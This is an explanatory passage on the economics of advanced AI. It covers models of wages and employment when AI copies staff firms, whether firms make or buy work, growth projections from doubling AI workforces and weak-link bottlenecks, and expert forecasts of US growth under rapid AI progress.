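Imas and colleagues use the same fourteen people to compare four levels of AI. Firms can sell to a large market, which buys almost any amount, or to a niche market, which buys at most 200 units. They express pay as a multiple of the cost of running one copy, and a person who stays out of these firms gets 0.25.

| Kind of AI | AI's task scores | AI's coordination | AI firms in the large market | Specialist's pay | Coordinator's pay | People employed |
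|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | About 7 copies each | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | About 7 copies each | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | One giant firm | 0.41 | 0.25 | 13 |
| Superintelligence | 12 | 1.05 | One giant firm | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

Minimal AGI is only as competent as the average person working alone. Everybody keeps a job, but specialists' pay falls by 30 percent and coordinators' by 46 percent. Pay falls because copies are not scarce, as people were. Firms keep adding copies until the price of a unit of output falls from 0.30 to 0.20, an AI firm's cost of producing it.

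Although a specialist's pay falls, it would buy slightly more of the product, rising from about 13.8 units before the AI arrives to 14.4 afterwards. She is worse off only if she spends enough of her income on things AI has not made cheaper, which might include housing.

Supercompetent AI beats every person at both tasks but coordinates no better than minimal AGI, so its firms still have about seven members. The two coordinators now earn more than the specialists, because they can raise the output of very productive copies. The specialists all work in the niche market.

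Supercooperative AI has the same task scores as minimal AGI but coordinates better, and one giant firm takes over the large market. About half of the coordinators' labour goes unused because the copies no longer need their help. Specialists keep their jobs in the niche market, which is too small for an AI firm to benefit fully from its scale.

Superintelligence is better than people at everything, and neither coordinator has a job. The specialists are still employed, for barely more than they would earn outside the firm, because they cost much less than a copy. Imas and colleagues limit this result to an AI that has only just reached superintelligence and do not predict employment beyond that point.

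### Gradual and sudden replacement

In the same model, human employment can decline slowly or abruptly. Imas and colleagues show both cases by raising the outside wage to 1, so that a person costs at least as much as a copy.

In the gradual case, people and copies work in the same firm. The AI coordinates at 0.96, and its scores at both tasks rise from 3 to 3.4. Each improvement makes it worth replacing a few more people, so the firm goes from the equivalent of 4.6 human specialists at the start to 2.4 when the AI scores 3.15 and none by about 3.30.

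In the sudden case, the AI's task scores stay at 4 while its coordination improves from 0.80. All twelve specialists have jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when AI firms can produce more cheaply than human firms and specialist employment drops to zero. The copies still score lower on competence than a balanced human team (4 versus 5), but they work in firms of about eleven, while human teams work best with six.

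People and copies tend to share a firm when each is good at what the other does badly, and to work in separate firms when they have similar skills but one group coordinates better. If specialists' jobs disappear suddenly, employment figures would give little warning, but wages would give some, because specialists' pay falls from 1.14 to 1 first.

The human firms in the example all become unprofitable at the same moment because they have identical costs. Real firms differ in their costs, customers and contracts, so they would probably not all close at once, but a small improvement in coordination could still put many out of business within a few years.

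Early data on companies don't show which path the economy is on. Imas and colleagues cite research finding that startups built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than similar startups, with smaller shares of managers and entry-level staff. They take this as a sign that firms will shrink before they grow. In their model, a firm that replaces people with copies that coordinate less well has a smaller optimal size. But size in the model includes both people and copies, while the startup figures cover only people. A startup that replaced a quarter of its staff with the same number of copies would employ fewer people but be the same size in the model. Imas and colleagues recommend collecting data on each firm's spending on AI as well as its payroll.

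### Making the work or buying it

In all these examples, copies reduce the cost of organising work inside a firm, but they could also reduce the cost of buying it from outside. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could do most of the tasks that make markets expensive to use: learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies. An agent could collect hundreds of quotes at once and negotiate for weeks without taking up anyone's time.

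By Coase's logic, cheaper contracting on its own would move work out of firms. Suppose a company can check a batch of invoices itself for $100. A supplier charges $90, but finding and supervising the supplier costs another $20, so the company does the work itself. If agents cut that $20 to $5, the total cost of using the supplier falls to $95, and the company saves money by outsourcing.

The comparison changes again once copies do the checking. If copies cost $10 wherever they run, a supplier adds $2 of profit, and the contract costs $1 to arrange, outsourcing costs $13. The company would then keep the work in-house unless coordinating its own copies cost more than $3. Patel similarly asks why a firm would pay another firm's markup if it could create the workers itself.

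The two views are compatible because each concentrates on one side of Coase's comparison. Shahidi and colleagues predict large shifts in what firms make and what they buy, but they do not say that all the work will move to markets. Their earlier draft explicitly excluded AI's effect on production costs. Patel concentrates on costs inside the firm. The outcome depends on whether market costs or internal costs fall further, and nobody has measured that for firms staffed largely by AI.

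Suppliers would keep customers most easily if they had something rivals couldn't copy. Patel's example is that General Motors could hire engineers as good as Tesla's but still lack Tesla's driving software and the data behind it. Chatterji and colleagues say AI might uncover competitors' secrets anyway. Firms sometimes avoid outsourcing because a supplier might learn too much, and they would have less reason to do so if secrets were impossible to keep.

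Patel also doubts that one firm would absorb the whole economy. A company needs profits and losses as an outside test of its internal plans, and it may lose touch with what customers want if it grows too large. Buying from independent firms can also limit the damage from an error that all of a company's copies share, but only if the suppliers use different models. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of the same agent in many firms could make the same mistake at once. They compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in 15 minutes.

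Responsibility is another reason to keep some work in-house. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) accepts that cheaper markets are a good reason to buy more from outside, but argues that an organisation may still have to explain and defend what it bought. A bank's agents could, within minutes, find a cheap outside service to assess loan applications. But if the service turned down a good customer, the bank would still have to justify the decision, and might need its own staff or copies to work out what had gone wrong.

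## Economic models of what more copies would produce

A firm with a large backlog of invoices gets about twice as many checked if it hires twice as many copies. A whole economy is different, because its buildings, power stations and farmland don't double when its workforce does. In economists' models, twice as many copies would produce anything from slightly more output to four times as much, depending on the assumptions about everything else.

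### A workforce that doubles every year

Cunningham works through a simple case. He imagines 100 million human-equivalent AGIs in the United States, one for each H100-equivalent chip likely to exist worldwide in 2030, and supposes that their number doubles every year. Each AGI counts as one more worker in the output formula that Barnett used for wages, here with two thirds of income going to labour (L) and one third to capital (K):

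Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

If labour doubles and nothing else changes, Cunningham's formula raises output by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. He puts the increase at one third, which is too low. Doubling the number of AGIs wouldn't double the total workforce at first, because the country already has about 170 million human workers. Going from 100 million AGIs to 200 million would raise the total by 37 percent and output by 23 percent. By the fifth year, people would be such a small part of the workforce that the total would nearly double annually.

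Higher output also pays for more capital, and Cunningham expects output to be roughly doubling every year "pretty soon" as a result. The table tests that claim, assuming that labour doubles from the start, firms invest 20 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and capital is initially worth 2.5 years of output.

| After | Labour | Capital | Output | Growth in the latest year |
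|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times | 1.03 times | 1.6 times | 60 percent |
| 3 years | 8 times | 1.3 times | 4.3 times | 66 percent |
| 5 years | 32 times | 2.1 times | 12.8 times | 75 percent |
| 10 years | 1,024 times | 25 times | 299 times | 94 percent |

Output comes close to doubling each year only after about ten years, because capital lags far behind labour. Even the first year's growth would be unprecedented in a large economy. Restrepo's result that output eventually grows in line with compute describes the end of this process, if nothing else stays scarce. Cunningham accepts that land, energy and minerals must eventually slow growth. They would probably do so long before output rose 299-fold.

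### More copies of a better model

Epoch AI argues that doubling the chips could more than double what AI produces. A developer can use extra chips to run more copies, and can also use them to train a better model for all the copies to run. Training and running are partly interchangeable. A model with more training may get an answer right on the first attempt, while a weaker one may need many attempts to do as well. Epoch AI summarises this as

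output ∝ I × Tᶜ

where I is the compute for running copies, T is the compute for training, and c measures how much running compute extra training saves. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP for training and the same amount for running copies. Doubling only the second amount doubles output. Doubling both quadruples it if c is 1, and multiplies it by 2.8 if c is 0.5.

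Economists make a similar argument about people. *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk about AI and growth, starts from the premise that doubling every input should double output, since one could build a second set of identical workplaces. Ideas raise output further, because any number of people can use the same idea without using it up. A trained model is like an idea, since any number of copies can run on the same weights.

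Epoch AI acknowledges that the trade-off usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude. At some point more training stops helping with a given task, and every token still takes some compute to produce. The formula also assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much work, and it ignores any fall in the price of that work. The extra gain comes from a developer's growing stock of chips over several rounds of training, so a customer who hires 2,000 copies for an afternoon instead of 1,000 doesn't get a better model.

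If AIs could also make chips, each doubling of the chip stock would speed up the next one. In Epoch AI's simplest example, growth accelerates without limit, but that example assumes that chips are the only capital, never wear out, and produce nothing except more chips.

### Three estimates of the gains

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models this feedback in an economy with people, buildings and natural resources. Investment pays for chips and research. Some of the resulting compute trains AI to do more kinds of task, and the rest runs "digital workers" on tasks that AI can already do. Their output pays for further investment.

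In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) found that under the model's default settings, economic growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. They then added three assumptions that slow growth: developers capture only part of the value they create, investors doubt how far automation can go, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent a year by the time AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

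These growth rates depend on AI continuing to learn new tasks. Under GATE's formula for combining tasks, unlimited copies doing 30 percent of tasks would multiply the economy's effective labour by only about 2.5, even if every displaced worker moved to the remaining tasks. Five years of 20 percent growth would use up that gain.

GATE's default settings also give some implausible results, including 23 percent growth in 2027 and $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025. Potlogea and Ho consider the growth figure extremely unlikely and can't fully explain the investment figure. One problem is that AIs without bodies can replace people at every task in the model, though many tasks would need robots. The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), adds that the model doesn't distinguish manual from mental tasks and leaves out rules that might reserve some jobs for people. The model also leaves out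 progress in technologies other than AI, which would raise growth.

Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, asked what would happen if AI automated only work that people can do remotely. He used GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and it labeled 34 percent of the tasks as doable remotely. He then assumed that AI multiplied the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000 and that half of the displaced workers moved to in-person work.

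The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. When σ is below 1, work that becomes plentiful shrinks as a share of the economy, as farming did after mechanisation. When σ is above 1, its share grows, as textiles did in Britain during the Industrial Revolution. Barnett finds that the US economy roughly doubles with σ at 0.5 and grows more than tenfold with σ at 10. He considers the second result more likely.

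He bases the high value partly on the pandemic. Roughly a third of American workers switched to remote work, yet output fell only 9.2 percent between late 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and some of that fall came from people leaving the workforce. This is weak evidence, because most people at home were still doing their usual jobs. It doesn't show that a hospital short of nurses could use more administrators instead. Studies of how easily skilled workers can replace unskilled ones are more relevant, and mostly put σ between 1 and 3, or perhaps near 4 after correcting for which results get published. But skilled work includes surgery and other jobs that nobody can do remotely.

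*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, compares an economy where AI only assists people with one where AI agents can replace them. In the second economy, agents substitute perfectly for people, each agent does the work of one to ten people, and the number of agents depends on the stock of computing hardware. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045 with different settings.

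| | Average growth a year | Median growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8 percent | 1.8 percent |
| AI as a tool | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent |
| AI as an autonomous worker | 5.8 percent | 4.6 percent |

By 2045, the economy with autonomous workers is on average 3.55 times as large as the one with tools. A few runs with explosive growth raise that average. Based on the difference between the median growth rates, the economy with autonomous workers would be only about 1.7 times as large. In 2 percent of the runs, the economy with tools grows faster because the autonomous workers are inefficient and short of compute.

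Sytsma points out that faster growth with agents is unsurprising, since the number of people limits growth only in the economy with tools. The size of the gap is more informative, and it depends heavily on how many workers a given amount of hardware can support. Sytsma varied that number a thousandfold, which is about the spread in estimates of how many workers OpenAI's chips could replace.

### Weak links

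If a hospital got unlimited free diagnoses but no additional nurses or beds, it would treat some patients sooner, but it couldn't treat an unlimited number. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. It calls essential tasks "weak links" because the scarcest ones limit total output however plentiful the others become.

If machines become infinitely productive at work that accounts for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

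(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the US economy. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that mental work as a whole makes up about a third of the economy. Unlimited mental work would raise output by 50 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer.

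They base that value on studies of how easily machines can replace workers in general, and most of these studies estimate an elasticity below 1. In their model, the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. They also note that computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even though a chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. One would expect this if cheap computing can't easily replace other inputs. But past computers could do only certain tasks, whereas an AGI could move to whichever task was scarce.

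Jones and Tonetti's model also lets machines take over more tasks over time. If machines improve as they have in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the existing trend. If they improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes rise without limit before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Even weak links that are eventually automated delay this explosion.

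The historical estimates behind these projections are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". By their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers in American business. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Weak links can also allow rapid growth for a few years. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set σ at 0.5 and consider only mental work. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030. The US economy is then 32 percent larger than it would have been without AI, and is growing 15 percent a year. In their other two scenarios, it is 1.6 and 8.3 percent larger. They give no probabilities for these outcomes. The Anthropic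 Institute published the paper.

### Bottlenecks that would remain with AGI

Cunningham again replies that if an essential task still needs people, AGI has not arrived. This is a good answer to some examples. Computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert, as Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, and an AGI could make that decision too.

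An AGI that matches people at every task would still have to wait when the bottleneck isn't a lack of ability. A crop takes a season to grow however many farmers there are, and a drug trial that follows patients for two years can't finish sooner.

Waiting for experiments matters most for Cunningham's claim about invention. He argues that if the research workforce grew by 100 percent a year instead of 5 percent, productivity would grow 20 times as fast. Jones and Tonetti report productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year for American business since 1950, so that would mean 24 percent a year. In Korinek and colleagues' model, by contrast, AI's help with research adds well under 1 percent to output per worker by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because physical tasks hold research back. They consider this a low estimate because their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation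 speed each other up.

Even an AGI that can control robots can't do physical work until someone builds them. Doubling the number of copies without adding robots would double the amount of desk work done but not the amount of plumbing. Until enough robots exist, the economy has the same weak links as one where AI can't do physical work at all.

Progress is also likely to be uneven. *On Not Feeling the AGI* quotes the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who argues that people want a mixture of goods, such as shoes and live concerts, and that AI will improve the production of some faster than others. Suppose output of one product grows 50 percent a year, output of another grows 10 percent, and consumers initially spend equally on both. With σ at 0.5, total output grows 27 percent in the first year but less than 12 percent in the tenth, because the slower product increasingly determines the total. Growth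 could slow in this way even if AGIs made both products.

Laws can also keep people in jobs that an AGI could do. Cunningham expects regulation to reduce output, but doubts that it could hold back such rapid growth for long, because people would have huge incentives to evade or break away from the rules. That may be true of rules that one country or state can undercut, but it seems less likely for courts and licensed professions, where a service may be worthless without legal recognition.

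He has a better answer on slow adoption. Suppose the economy closes about 3.5 percent of the gap between actual and potential output each year, a rate that would halve a fixed gap in 20 years. If potential output follows the path in the first table, actual output is 1.8 times its starting level after five years and 6.6 times after eight. The lag delays the boom by several years but doesn't prevent it. This assumes, though, that firms can close the same fraction of the gap no matter how large it gets. In the eighth year they would have to add more than two and a half times the original economy's output, and nothing in the history of slower technologies shows that they could.

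### What experts forecast

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. To separate views about AI from views about economics, the survey asked for forecasts of the US economy under three scenarios for AI progress by 2030.

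In the rapid scenario, AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people and just as cheaply and reliably, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average. The table shows each group's median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s.

| Group | Own overall expectation | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
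| AI experts | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Forecasters with strong track records | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| General public | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent |

All of these are far below the growth rates in GATE or in Cunningham's thought experiment. The economists' forecasts still imply that the economy in 2050 would be about 25 percent larger with rapid progress than they otherwise expect. The economists were also very unsure, with a typical range of 1 to 7 percent growth in the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists their reasons for expecting moderate growth, including the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity, the time needed to build power plants and data centres, and an ageing population.

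Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. But Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts remained when they all considered the same scenario. In the rapid scenario, though, AI surpasses people at "most" tasks, and respondents may have imagined very different things about the rest. If the remaining tasks are weak links, growth could be 3 percent or 30 percent depending on whether AI surpasses people at most tasks or all of them.

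The survey is better evidence of what economists believe than of what will happen, because nobody has seen an economy like the one in the rapid scenario. Also, only about 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed it.

### The parameter behind most of the disagreement

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between the two groups to weak links, whose strength depends on σ. To see the effect of σ, suppose desk work makes up a third of an economy and in-person work the rest. Copies multiply the amount of desk work, while in-person work stays the same. The table shows how many times larger total output becomes.

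| σ | Where the value comes from | Desk work × 2 | × 10 | × 100 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | Korinek and colleagues; Barnett's low case | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| 0.61 | GATE's default setting | 1.22 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.87 |
| 1 | The dividing line | 1.26 | 2.15 | 4.64 | No limit |
| 4 | Skilled and unskilled workers | 1.31 | 3.47 | 25 | No limit |
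| 10 | Barnett's high case | 1.33 | 3.79 | 31 | No limit |

With a hundred times as much desk work, the economy grows by 19 percent in the first row and about 31-fold in the last. Models whose results seem very different can agree closely when they use the same σ. At a σ of 0.5, unlimited desk work increases output by 50 percent in Jones and Tonetti's formula. Barnett gets a doubling at the same value, mainly because he moves half of the displaced workers into in-person jobs, which raises the increase to about 90 percent.

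The values of σ aren't perfectly comparable, because some models apply it to individual tasks and others to broad types of work. σ probably also rises over time. A clinic can't replace a nurse with software overnight, but over ten years it could redesign its services so that more patients get advice by video. A low value may therefore suit forecasts for the next few years, and a higher one forecasts for 2050. If AGIs with enough robots could also do in-person work, the amount of that work would no longer be fixed and the table would no longer apply.

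Total output would be a poor early guide to which row is right. Doubling desk work raises output by 14 to 33 percent, depending on the row, and other changes in the economy could easily hide a difference that small. Desk work's share of income would be more informative. It starts at 33 percent, and after one doubling it falls to 9 percent if σ is 0.3 but rises to 46 percent if σ is 4.
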